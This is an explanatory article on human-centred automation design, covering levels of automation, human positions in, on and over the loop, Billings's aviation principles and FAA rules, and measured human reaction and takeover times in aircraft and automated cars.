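# Human-centred design of AI systems, and what happens when decisions must be faster than people

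## What is human-centred design, and how do people share work with automated systems?

Human-centred design is an approach to building machines and software that starts from what their users are trying to do, what they do well or badly, and the conditions they work in. It comes out of ergonomics, the study of how people interact with the other parts of a system. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists and engineers have applied the same thinking to automation, where a machine takes over work that a person used to do.

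Work shared with automated systems can differ greatly in pace. A bank clerk whose computer recommends refusing a loan can open the file, check the applicant's income, phone with a question and overrule the recommendation, and little harm follows if this takes until the afternoon. When a car's sensors detect an obstacle that the driver has not yet seen, the car brakes on its own, because a driver who first had to look, understand and move a foot to the pedal might well hit it. Either person may later have to answer for the outcome, but only the clerk takes part in the decision.

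### The design process

The standard account of the process is ISO 9241-210. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) is its second edition, a minor revision of a text from 2010 that had itself taken the place of an older standard, ISO 13407. The principles have hardly changed along the way, and ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, reviewed the 2019 text in 2025 and kept it in force. The aim is usability, which the standard defines as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, in a particular setting. Four activities lead there:

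1. Understand and specify the context of use, meaning the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. For the loan program this would include how many files a clerk handles in a day.
2. Specify the user requirements, for instance that the clerk can see which facts led to a recommendation.
3. Produce design solutions, from rough sketches to working prototypes.
4. Evaluate the designs against the requirements, with users, and go back to whichever earlier activity the results call into question.

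The method includes repetition because, according to ISO, nobody can specify every detail of the interaction at the start. Many needs become clear only when people have a possible solution in front of them. Evaluation continues after delivery through long-term monitoring of the product in use. Under the standard, the design team should have a mix of skills. The standard uses the term "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never operate it, such as the loan applicant or a pedestrian in front of the car.

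ISO's examples of interactive systems range from vending machines to process control and automated banking, but the document is a guide for people who manage design projects and does not cover health or safety in detail. A designer deciding how much of the braking a car should do on its own has to consult other research.

### Dividing the work

Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which functions go to the person and which to the machine. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) called it "still a kind of art" and sorted the traditional methods into comparison, leftover and economic allocation.

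The practice of dividing work by comparing people with machines goes back to the psychologist Paul Fitts. In 1951, writing about how to improve air traffic control, he listed what "men are better at", including judgement and improvisation, and what "machines are better at", including speed and tireless repetition. A designer using such a list assigns each function to whichever is better at it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan regards Fitts's list as well out of date. His *Automation as alien* (2014) points out that sensors and computers have since overtaken people at many of the things Fitts thought people did better. Updating the list would not settle how to divide the work, either. The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020), adapting a set of caveats that Sheridan published in 2002, notes that there is no agreement on how best to match tasks to people and machines.

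In leftover allocation, designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. Economic allocation also leaves the operator any job that a machine could do but that would cost more to automate than it would save. Inagaki objects that both methods treat operators like machine parts, and that people may find it hard to make sense of the resulting collection of duties.

Comparison at least takes human abilities into account, but like the other methods it gives a fixed answer, even though conditions change. An operator who outperforms the machine in the morning may not do so after ten hours at work, or with only seconds to act. So designers have to decide who does what *and when*. Inagaki gives the example of a man driving fast on a dark night when the car's computer warns of an obstacle ahead. He sees nothing and wonders whether the alarm is false. If he slows down anyway,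 the braking remains his job. If he does not respond, the computer may have to brake, which would shift the job from him to the computer within a few seconds.

Automation that shifts work like this, in response to something it measures, is called adaptive automation. The trigger may be an event, such as the unanswered warning, or a continuous measurement of the person, such as steering activity low enough to suggest drowsiness. Sheridan contrasts this with adaptable automation, in which only the human changes the settings, and he judged in 2014 that nearly all automation in aviation was adaptable. Adaptive systems are hard to reconcile with a central rule of human-centred automation, that the human must remain in command.

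### Ten levels of automation

So far, each function has been assigned to either a person or a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed finer distinctions because they were studying remotely controlled underwater vehicles, whose operators might direct a mechanical arm movement by movement or leave part of the job to a computer. Their ten-level scale of automation has been in use ever since. The table gives the scale in its later, more familiar wording, slightly simplified, and uses the loan application as an example.

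| Level | What the computer does | The loan application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all | The clerk reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every possible answer |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows two or three answers |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "refuse" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | The refusal goes out once the clerk clicks "approve" |
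| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time | The refusal goes out at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | The refusal goes out and the clerk gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | The clerk can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if the computer so decides | The clerk gets a notice in cases that the program selects |
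| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | The refusal goes out and the clerk has no part in it |

Versions of the scale differ, so "level 3" alone can mislead. In the Aerospace Corporation's version, the computer suggests a single option at level 3, one step earlier than in the table. Sheridan published a version with only nine levels in 2014. Inagaki adds a level 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it.

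The versions agree about levels 5 and 6, and the important difference between these levels is what happens when the human does nothing. If the clerk goes to lunch and forgets the file, no letter leaves the bank at level 5, but the refusal goes out at level 6. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the human at level 5 as a gate, without whom the process cannot produce a decision, and the human at level 6 as a switch, who can redirect a process that runs anyway. They see this as a difference in kind, although the scale presents it as one more step.

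Researchers had usually treated automation as all or nothing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) explored intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, and so better prepared when they have to assist the automation.

### Four functions that designers can automate separately

A single number for the level of automation doesn't show which part of the job the machine is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore gives a separate level to each of four types of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out.

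The collision-warning system on aircraft, known as TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), makes a good example, and Inagaki works through it.

- **Acquiring information.** TCAS transmits a query on 1030 MHz. Transponders on nearby aircraft reply on 1090 MHz, and the replies yield each aircraft's position and altitude.
- **Analysing it.** The software runs tests on range and altitude to establish whether another aircraft is a threat.
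- **Selecting an action.** Against a threat, TCAS selects a climb or a descent that will leave enough vertical distance. If the other aircraft also carries TCAS, the two units coordinate their choices.
- **Carrying it out.** TCAS does not do this. It issues the manoeuvre as advice, and the pilot flies it or disregards it.

On the ten-level scale, the machine acquires and analyses information almost unaided, while selection is at about level 4 and flying is at level 1. The car that brakes for an unseen obstacle performs the same functions, but it also automates the last one, carrying out the action. A warning system and an emergency brake can sense and calculate in much the same way, so they differ mostly in that last function.

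### In, on and over the loop

Writers on AI tend to speak of a human "in the loop" instead of using the numbers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where the human was there to prevent unintended harm, to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training.

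*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes three positions a person can take. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, such as a loan above a certain value. A person *on the loop* watches and can interrupt, as with a stream of fraud alerts. A person *over the loop* sets the objectives and reviews results in aggregate, for example when a bank audits a year of refusals. One organisation can use all three at once, with the closest control where the stakes are highest.

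The gate and the switch that Baum and Laux describe distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. Someone whose signature is mandatory is in the loop, however routine signing has become, because no decision takes effect without it. The same person can also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs the driver's confirmation for every lane change (in the loop), picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. If the driver can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, they still have some influence over emergency braking. Baum and Laux count this as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop. In the threefold vocabulary it belongs over the loop, since the driver sets terms for a whole class of decisions without intervening in any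 individual one.

The term "on the loop" has no settled meaning. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses it for supervising a system in real time and intervening when needed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses it for operations so fast, or so rich in data, that nobody expects a person to step in before an error occurs; people can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour from outside. A reader told that a system has "a human on the loop" therefore still has to ask whether that person could stop a mistake or would only find out about it.

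### Situation awareness

In any of these positions a person has to know what is going on, which is usually called situation awareness. The National Academies use Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A driver perceives brake lights ahead, comprehends that the lorry is stopping, and projects that the gap will close before the next junction. Someone can perceive the elements without comprehending them or projecting what they will do. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley found 47 studies across a variety of fields in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed.

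People who work with automation also need to be aware of the machine itself. Sheridan gives the example of Asiana flight 214. As it approached San Francisco in 2013, the pilot's actions put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. The two pilots and the observer in the cockpit all failed to notice the change. The aircraft lost height and then speed, and struck the seawall.

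### Authority and responsibility

Authority is the power to decide on an action and carry it out. Responsibility is having to answer for the result. A pilot who receives a TCAS advisory has both, but automation can separate them. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs in which operators had great responsibility but very little to do.

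Darapaneni and colleagues give a hypothetical example from lending. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, proposes which borrowers' accounts a finance company should freeze. An employee reviews about 300 proposals a day and has the authority to reject any of them. They argue that the company is still accountable for the frozen accounts, because the review is a control the company put in place and does not transfer accountability to the reviewer. They add that no court has yet decided how to divide responsibility between the company and the reviewer.

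Authority and responsibility are split more sharply in the car. For a second or two, a machine has the authority to brake, but it cannot be held responsible, so responsibility has to fall on a driver, a manufacturer or someone else who did not make that decision. Sheridan found this unclear even in aviation, where an accident may result from a small miscommunication between the crew and the software, and he wanted system developers to adopt a policy stating who has authority and who is responsible.

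## What do the principles of human-centred automation require, and why?

The usual form of the rule that the human must remain in command comes from Charles Billings, a specialist in aerospace medicine at NASA's Ames Research Center. The US airlines' trade association had complained that the industry lacked a scientifically based philosophy for deciding which tasks to give to pilots and which to machines. Billings tried to supply one in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He later extended it from aircraft to the whole aviation system in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996) and in a book, *Aviation Automation* (1997).

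Flying had not become more dangerous. Crews were flying sound aircraft into the ground far less often than before 1975, when airliners began to carry automatic ground proximity warnings. But Billings noticed a new class of accident that arose from the interaction between the crew and the automation. In accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the crews had apparently not checked before takeoff that their aircraft were set up correctly, and the devices that should have warned them did not work. Billings thought long experience of reliable warnings might have changed how the crews behaved.

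### From responsibility to command

*Issues Concerning Human-Centered Intelligent Systems* (1997), a talk Billings gave to a National Science Foundation workshop, starts from the premise that humans are responsible for "outcomes in human-machine systems." He treats it as an axiom that they must therefore be in command of those systems. Command means full authority, which means having "the means to intervene constructively in the processes".

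US federal regulations already made the pilot in command of a civil aircraft ultimately responsible for the safety of the flight, and gave that pilot almost unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. Billings worried that designers could now take back some of this authority almost unnoticed, because doing so might need only a line or two of source code.

Billings also wanted to keep people in command because automation fails, and digital equipment fails unpredictably. Somebody then has to detect the failure, correct its effects and keep the flight going until the machine can resume. He concluded that designers must not use automation to put an aircraft into a condition that the crew could not manage if the automation failed.

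Billings argued that better machines would not remove the need for a crew, because people are good at picking out a signal from noise, reasoning under uncertainty and forming general concepts, and because aviation keeps producing situations nobody designed for. He cited the catastrophic engine failure on a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989. This part of his case depends on what computers can do, so technical progress could weaken it more easily than the part about responsibility.

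### What an operator needs in order to command

A pilot can have full authority and still be unable to use it, so Billings derives six further requirements, or corollaries, from the axiom.

The person in command must be *involved*, with an active role in either flying the aircraft or managing the people and machines that do. When an engine failed on a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco, the autopilot compensated until it was working at its limits, and the crew missed several visible signs of this. Billings thought the crew had become too remote from the details of the operation. One remedy he considered was to require the pilot's consent before the machine acts, instead of letting it act unless the pilot objects. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep such consent from becoming perfunctory.

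To stay involved, the operator must be *informed*. Billings wrote that without information a pilot's decisions approach randomness, but that too much information can be at least as dangerous as too little. Pilots also need information about the automation, so the operator must be *able to monitor* it. Many aircraft systems alerted the pilot only once they had failed. Billings wanted them to show that they were still working properly, because a pilot who has to take over immediately must already know what the system has been doing.

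To monitor the automation, pilots need a mental model of its normal behaviour so that they can recognise departures from it. The automation must therefore be *predictable*, so that they can form this model. Some autopilots occasionally turned an aircraft away from the runway when they were supposed to line it up with the radio beam leading there. According to the researcher Earl Wiener, whom Billings cites, pilots of highly automated aircraft often asked what the automation was doing and why.

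People make mistakes too, so the automation must be *able to monitor the operator*. Pilots had at least twice closed the fuel valves on both engines of a twin-engined aircraft in flight, and a computer could easily query such an order. It is much harder for a computer to judge what a pilot is thinking because, as Billings points out, a deliberate decision to do nothing looks the same from outside as a failure to act. The car's computer in Inagaki's example has the same difficulty when the driver does not respond to a warning of an obstacle on a dark road.

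Finally, each must *know the other's intent*, since nobody can tell an error from a sensible action without knowing its purpose. Pilots tell air traffic controllers their intentions by filing a flight plan, and controllers reply with a clearance. This exchange becomes less certain in an emergency. Billings cites a study in which handling an emergency led to a further problem in about a third of cases, most often for other aircraft. He thought better communication of intent would probably have prevented some of these problems.

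### When there is no time

The corollaries describe how well prepared an operator must be but include little about how long the operator has to act. Billings did, however, write that designers must use automation where a task is so time-critical that people may be unable to perform it effectively. He also accepted that a pilot might have no time to evaluate a machine's decision to avoid terrain, another aircraft or wind shear (a sudden change in the wind).

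He offered two ways of keeping the pilot informed in such cases. The machine can warn the pilot before it acts or calls for action, as TCAS, the collision-warning system, does when it alerts the pilot to nearby traffic before calling for a manoeuvre. Or pilots can learn the machine's rules so thoroughly that they understand and accept what it will do, in which case they judge the rules well before the event.

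Billings went further and allowed that automation might take command in situations defined in advance. In 1991 the warning systems for terrain, traffic and wind shear only gave advice, but he expected designers to soon let them act independently. He asked whether the industry should permit this and gave no general answer. But he said that before the aviation community considered letting automation bypass its human operators, designers would have to show conclusively that it had no failures or inadequacies that people would have to compensate for.

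It is not entirely clear how these exceptions fit with the axiom. Billings defines human-centred automation as automation "designed to work cooperatively with human operators in the pursuit of stated objectives". This definition excludes fully autonomous systems, because people have no critical role in them once they are designed. He also calls human-centred automation a "systems concept". Perhaps the best reading is that the pilot must command the flight as a whole, but parts of the aircraft may act by themselves.

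### From principles to requirements

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), turned the principles into design rules in *Automation*, a chapter in the 2003 edition of its Human Factors Design Standard. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and its rule on command is a requirement: "Automated systems shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role." The FAA credits the rule to Billings and gives his two reasons, that the user is ultimately responsible for the task and that automation can fail.

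| Billings's principle | Corresponding FAA rule | Force |
|---|---|---|
| The human is in command | Automation does not remove the user from the command role | Shall |
| The operator is involved | Users have relevant and meaningful tasks, whatever the level of automation | Shall |
| The operator is informed | The system makes its failures unmistakable | Shall |
| | The system shows its operating mode, function and output | Should |
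| The operator can monitor the automation | Users can follow the state of hardware and software, including trends | Shall |
| The automation is predictable | Users know what the automation is for and how it will affect the operation | Shall |
| The automation monitors the operator | The system can warn of user errors | Should |
| Each knows the other's intent | The system keeps the user informed of its intent | Should |

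The FAA made most of the operator's side of the relationship compulsory, but only recommended that machines monitor for the operator's errors. It also turned Billings's limit on designers into a requirement that a system not depend so heavily on automation, or on skills that automation has eroded, that people can no longer recover from an emergency or operate it by hand.

The FAA also recommends, citing Inagaki among others, that automation should not be able to veto a user's action without leaving a means of override, "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision". The rule on command contains no such exception, and the FAA does not explain how a user whose action the machine has vetoed remains in command. The two conflict if the command rule applies to every action. A designer could reconcile them, as with Billings, by taking command to cover the task as a whole.

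### Does responsibility justify command?

Sidney Dekker, a professor who knew Billings, recalls him describing the link between responsibility and authority as a matter of fairness. In Dekker's *Human-centred automation for ATM* (air traffic management), Billings argues that nobody can hold controllers responsible for something they lack full authority over.

This argument seems right, but it only rules out giving someone responsibility without authority, and changing either one would avoid that. Billings concludes that the person must have the authority because he treats the responsibility as fixed, which it more or less was for an airline captain. It is less obviously fixed for the driver of a car that brakes on its own. In that case, one could make the manufacturer responsible for the braking instead of giving the driver authority over it.

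The inference also assumes that the person can use the authority. Suppose a carmaker fitted a dashboard button for cancelling the airbag. Drivers would gain formal authority over the airbag, but in a crash it would inflate before any of them could reach the button. By Billings's own definition, these drivers would not be in command, because they would have no means to intervene constructively. And if it is unfair to hold people responsible for what they cannot control, it would be unfair to hold these drivers responsible for the airbag, even with the button.

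Automation can fail, which is a separate reason for human command, but here too a person has to notice the fault and correct it in time. How difficult this is depends on the situation the failure creates. If an automatic emergency brake fails, the driver can still use the pedal, and is no worse off than in an ordinary car unless the system has made them less attentive. Recovery can be harder when people use automation to work closer to the limits than they could manage alone. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) pointed out that congested airspace can take more traffic only if aircraft fly closer together, and that better data on each flight could make this safe. If the computers supporting those smaller distances failed, controllers might be unable to keep the aircraft apart by hand. The requirement that people be able to recover when automation fails matters most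 in cases like this.

Being faster does not by itself mean that a machine should have the last word. Some airliners have envelope protection, software that stops pilots from flying outside set limits. According to the National Research Council, pilots of the Airbus A320 can exceed the limits only by turning off certain flight control computers, whereas the limits on the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 are "soft" and the crew can override them. Billings favoured soft limits. He described a wide-body airliner whose crew had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several cases in which pilots exceeded the permitted loads on the aircraft and nearly all recovered, though with damage. He argued that hard limits would have made these manoeuvres impossible. His examples show that a hard limit can prevent a manoeuvre the crew needs, but a designer would also need to know how often one would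 have prevented an accident, which the examples do not show.

### Control and automation as two dimensions

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, plots automation and human control on separate axes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), so a design can score high on both. Disputes like the one over envelope protection suggest that more automation means less human control. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale implies the same, because it runs in a single line from full human control to full automation. Shneiderman considers the scale "mind-limiting" for this reason.

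| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Piano, bicycle | Digital camera |
| **Low human control** | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

A phone camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand, while the user points it, zooms, sees a preview and decides when to take the picture. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can touch the screen to correct it. Shneiderman counts this as high automation combined with high human control, and he aims for this combination in most tasks, especially complex and poorly understood ones.

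Shneiderman's medical example has higher stakes. Some hospital patients control their own pain relief by squeezing a trigger on a pump. In a simple version, the patient decides when to have a dose, and the pump prevents an overdose by refusing another for six to ten minutes and capping the total over a few hours. In the version he prefers, the patient still asks for the drug, but software chooses a suitable dose using sensors and data about the patient. The patient can also find out why the pump limits the drug, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

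Human control and automation coexist in these designs partly because the person and the machine handle different decisions. For example, the photographer chooses the picture while the software sets the aperture. There is also usually time to correct a mistake. There is much less room to divide decisions this way with an airbag, because a crash involves essentially one decision, whether to inflate, and it must be made almost immediately.

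Shneiderman recognises this by giving rapid action its own region, in the corner with high automation and low human control. He places airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons there, and writes that in these applications "there is no time for human intervention or control". Because failure has such serious consequences, he requires people to design the devices extremely carefully and test them extensively before they act, and to monitor them in use on a large scale afterwards so that designers can improve them.

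Shneiderman also warns against too much automation. His main example is MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It relied on a single sensor for the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air, the manual did not describe it, and pilots had no training in overriding it. In Billings's terms, the pilots were neither informed about the system nor able to predict what it would do. But Shneiderman thinks people can have too much control as well, and approves of the interlock that keeps pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor indicates the aircraft is on the ground.

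Shneiderman uses the corner of the diagram where the airbag sits for both relatively well-understood, predictable tasks, such as changing gear, and tasks that are too fast for people. But a task can be too fast for people before anyone understands it well enough to hand it over safely. Defensive weapons belong in that corner because they have to act quickly, yet he blames excessive autonomy for the Patriot missile system's shooting down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War. The diagram does not separate the two kinds of task, and Shneiderman leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future research.

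### Oversight of AI

Much of Billings's case reappears in recent work on AI. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) argues that AI systems should be designed to work with people as a team, because AI cannot be relied on to cope alone with situations outside its training. Billings had made a similar argument about flight computers and unforeseen failures.

Shneiderman rejects calling computers teammates or collaborators and says they should simply support what people do. Billings called automation a tool but also wanted it to be a valued member of the cockpit team, and asked that it and the crew know each other's intentions. The choice of words matters mainly for responsibility, because people expect a teammate to answer for a share of the result, which a computer cannot do. It makes little difference when a decision is due in a fraction of a second, because a person has no time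 to consult a teammate or operate a tool.

A framework from 2026 divides human oversight of AI into four activities: monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding what to do and intervening. Billings's principles cover monitoring and intervention, but listing assessment and decision separately makes it easier to see where oversight fails. A driver cannot complete any of the four before the airbag must deploy. The finance company employee who reviews 300 proposals a day to freeze accounts can reject any of them, but in an eight-hour day has an average of about a minute and a half for each, which may be too little to assess the risk properly.

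### Sheridan's objections

Sheridan was sceptical about much of the advice called human-centred automation. In 1995 and again in 2002, he raised objections to its usual maxims. Two of these objections concern speed.

One maxim is to keep the human in the control loop. Sheridan objects that people can handle control tasks only below about one cycle a second, where a cycle is one complete swing of whatever the person is trying to correct. Keeping a person in a faster loop can make control worse. Suppose gusts push a vehicle left for half a second and then right for half a second, completing one cycle each second. If the driver corrects for the leftward push half a second late, the wind is already pushing right and the correction adds to the error. The driver would do better to leave the wheel alone. Paying closer attention doesn't solve the problem, because it comes from the delay between seeing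 and acting.

The other maxim, that the human should have final authority over the automation, is close to Billings's axiom. Sheridan objects that this is not always the safest arrangement. Final authority makes a difference only when the person and the machine disagree, or when the person has not responded and the machine is ready to act. It improves safety if the person is more likely to be right in those cases, or if the person's mistakes would do less harm. That is plausible when a pilot can see something the designers never considered, but much less plausible when time runs out before the person has understood the situation. If Inagaki's night driver had final authority and did not see the obstacle in time, a car that had to wait for his consent would hit it.

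## How much time does a person need to understand and act?

Whether Inagaki's night driver can stop in time comes down to a sum. He has to notice the warning, understand it, decide what to do and move his foot to the brake, and then the car has to slow down. He avoids the obstacle only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond ≤ time available.

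The time available runs from the first usable sign of danger to the moment of harm, so a sensor that detects an obstacle sooner gives the driver more time. Noticing ends when the driver becomes aware of the sign. Understanding covers the second and third levels of situation awareness, comprehension and projection. Deciding is choosing a response, and acting is carrying it out with a hand or a foot. The system then takes time to respond. A car takes seconds to stop and an airliner takes seconds to climb out of another's path, but a bank's computer can hold back a letter almost at once.

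The time budget is the time available minus the system's response time. It ends at the last moment when action still helps, and the four human terms have to fit within it. Adding them up is a simplification, since a driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong, but it shows where the time goes and which part a designer could save.

### Reacting to an expected signal

People are fastest when they are waiting for a signal and already know what to do about it. In 1983 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell, who studied how people use computers, condensed laboratory results on such tasks into the Model Human Processor. It treats the mind as three processors, each with a cycle time:

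| Processor | Typical cycle | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual (registers the signal) | 100 milliseconds | 50–200 |
| Cognitive (connects it with a response) | 70 milliseconds | 25–170 |
| Motor (starts the movement) | 70 milliseconds | 30–100 |

Pressing a key when a light comes on takes one cycle each of perception, thought and movement, or about 240 milliseconds in total. The total ranges from 105 milliseconds with the fastest cycle times to 470 with the slowest. If the person is looking elsewhere, moving their eyes to the light typically adds another 230 milliseconds.

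Events that fall within a single perceptual cycle tend to merge. In one experiment, people listened to bursts of clicks and reported how many they had heard. At ten clicks a second they counted correctly, but at 30 a second they still heard only about ten, because roughly three clicks fell into each cycle. A person watching a process that changes 30 times a second would miss most of the changes, however closely they watched. People also take 200 to 500 milliseconds to perceive the result of their own movement, which fits Sheridan's remark that they can control things only at frequencies below about one cycle a second.

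Choosing between responses takes longer than making a single one. Hick's law, named after the psychologist William Hick, gives the time for a choice among *n* equally likely alternatives as

*T* = *b* × log₂(*n* + 1),

where *b* is about 150 milliseconds and the 1 allows for the possibility of not responding at all. Suppose a pilot can climb, descend or turn. With three alternatives, log₂(4) is 2, so the choice takes about 300 milliseconds. Seven alternatives would take 450. Because the growth is logarithmic, extra options cost little as long as the person knows them well and can tell at once which one the signal calls for. TCAS, which picks the manoeuvre for the pilot, would save only 150 milliseconds by this formula. It probably saves far more by working out which manoeuvre is right, a task that Hick's law leaves out.

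Reactions outside the laboratory are slower, even to a plain signal. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people in an automated car had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. They took 0.87 seconds on average, more than three times as long as the key press in the model.

### Taking over from a car that drives itself

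Drivers of automated cars are often much less prepared than that. Some systems let them read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, in which drivers took over after such a signal or after something went wrong on the road. They counted the time until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across 520 experimental conditions, the average was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The fastest condition averaged 0.69 seconds and the slowest 19.79.

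That standard deviation describes how the averages differed between conditions, and individual drivers vary more. In a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warned that some participants could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Most drivers are somewhat faster than the mean and a minority are much slower, so a car designed for the average driver would give too little time to the people most likely to crash.

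In the meta-analysis, drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than drivers who were not. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

Time pressure mattered as much as any of these. When Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, drivers with a large time budget took 1.35 seconds longer than drivers with a small one. In the most urgent situations, the average was 2.25 seconds. The slowest average, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where drivers presumably took longer because they could. So the 2.72-second figure partly reflects how quickly people think they need to take over, as well as how quickly they can.

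*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews evidence that drivers who have little time to take over control do so sooner but drive worse, often because they overreact. They may steer when they should have braked, or brake much too hard. Some of the time they save is time they would otherwise have spent understanding the situation, so designers cannot simply give people less time.

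The setting of the experiment matters too, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis, from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported. People can be very slow when nothing is urgent. EE World, a trade publication, reports that Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found such takeovers lasting from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

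### Awareness returns after the hands

A driver who has turned the wheel has acted, but may not yet know what is happening on the road. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, measured the two separately. They put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator on a motorway. Some drove by hand, some watched the automation, some read newspaper articles on a tablet and some played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to put down. When the car asked them to take over, the most distracted drivers needed the following times:

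| By the time 90 per cent of drivers had… | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|
| looked at the road | 3–4 |
| put their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 |
| switched off the automation | 7–8 |
| glanced at a mirror and at the speedometer | 12–15 |

These times are longer than the average in the meta-analysis partly because they include all but the slowest tenth of drivers, which also makes them more useful to a designer. Kuehn and colleagues treat the last row as a sign that drivers were becoming aware of the traffic around them. By then, a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour has covered 400 to 500 metres. Automation accounts for only part of the delay, because drivers who had been steering by hand also took time to check their mirrors. The distracted drivers were up to five seconds slower than these manual drivers, and even those who had only been watching the automation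 reacted later than the manual drivers did.

A glance at a mirror is only a rough measure of awareness, since people can look without taking anything in. Other methods also suggest that understanding takes several seconds. Lu (2019) showed 34 people traffic clips lasting one to 20 seconds and found that the longer they watched, the better they knew how many cars were around them. In another paper, Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research estimating that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness.

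Britain has to decide how much time its rules for self-driving cars should give a person to take over. The first system it approved keeps the car in its lane on motorways and gives the person in the driving seat ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a study for the Department for Transport, tested 97 people in two simulators while they read, ate pretend popcorn, solved puzzles or used a phone. The researchers did not mention the ten-second rule and asked people to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe. Many took over quickly, but some took longer than ten seconds, and even putting the lid back on a pen could delay a driver.

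Participants rarely checked their mirrors after the request and looked mainly at the road and the speedometer. Those using phones often took over quickly but kept using them. A prompt takeover can therefore be a poor sign of an attentive driver, yet a rule that measures only how soon a driver takes the controls would count these people among the best performers. The drivers did not know they had a deadline, so the experiment cannot show how many would have missed it if they had known.

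### How much warning designers give

Warning systems differ widely in how much time they leave for all this. Inagaki compares two on airliners with one in cars:

| Warning | How far ahead it comes |
|---|---|
| TCAS advisory to climb or descend | 15–35 seconds before the aircraft are closest |
| Terrain warning in an airliner | 20–30 seconds before a possible collision with the ground |
| Collision warning in a car | A few seconds before a possible collision |

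Pilots should respond to a TCAS advisory within five seconds. That leaves 10 to 30 seconds, most of the time available, for the aircraft to gain or lose height. Five seconds is enough largely because the computer has already done the analysis and pilots train for the manoeuvre. The terrain system also gives the crew a milder alert some 40 to 60 seconds ahead, so that they can prepare. Car drivers have less training than pilots and far less time to respond.

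At 30 metres a second, or 108 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before the brakes come on. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds, about the average in the meta-analysis, travels 81 metres. If the brakes then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, as they might on a dry road, it needs another 56 metres to stop. If a warning comes when the car is four seconds, or 120 metres, from a stationary obstacle, the driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds stops about 19 metres short of it, and the driver who takes 2.7 seconds hits it at about 60 kilometres an hour.

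Takeover requests can come earlier because the car can usually foresee the reason for them, such as the end of the stretch of road it can handle. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time budgets range from about 5 to 15 seconds. Seven seconds is a common choice, although in the experiment that made it popular, drivers still had little situation awareness at that point. These researchers usually count the time budget up to the collision or the system's limit, so it has to include any braking.

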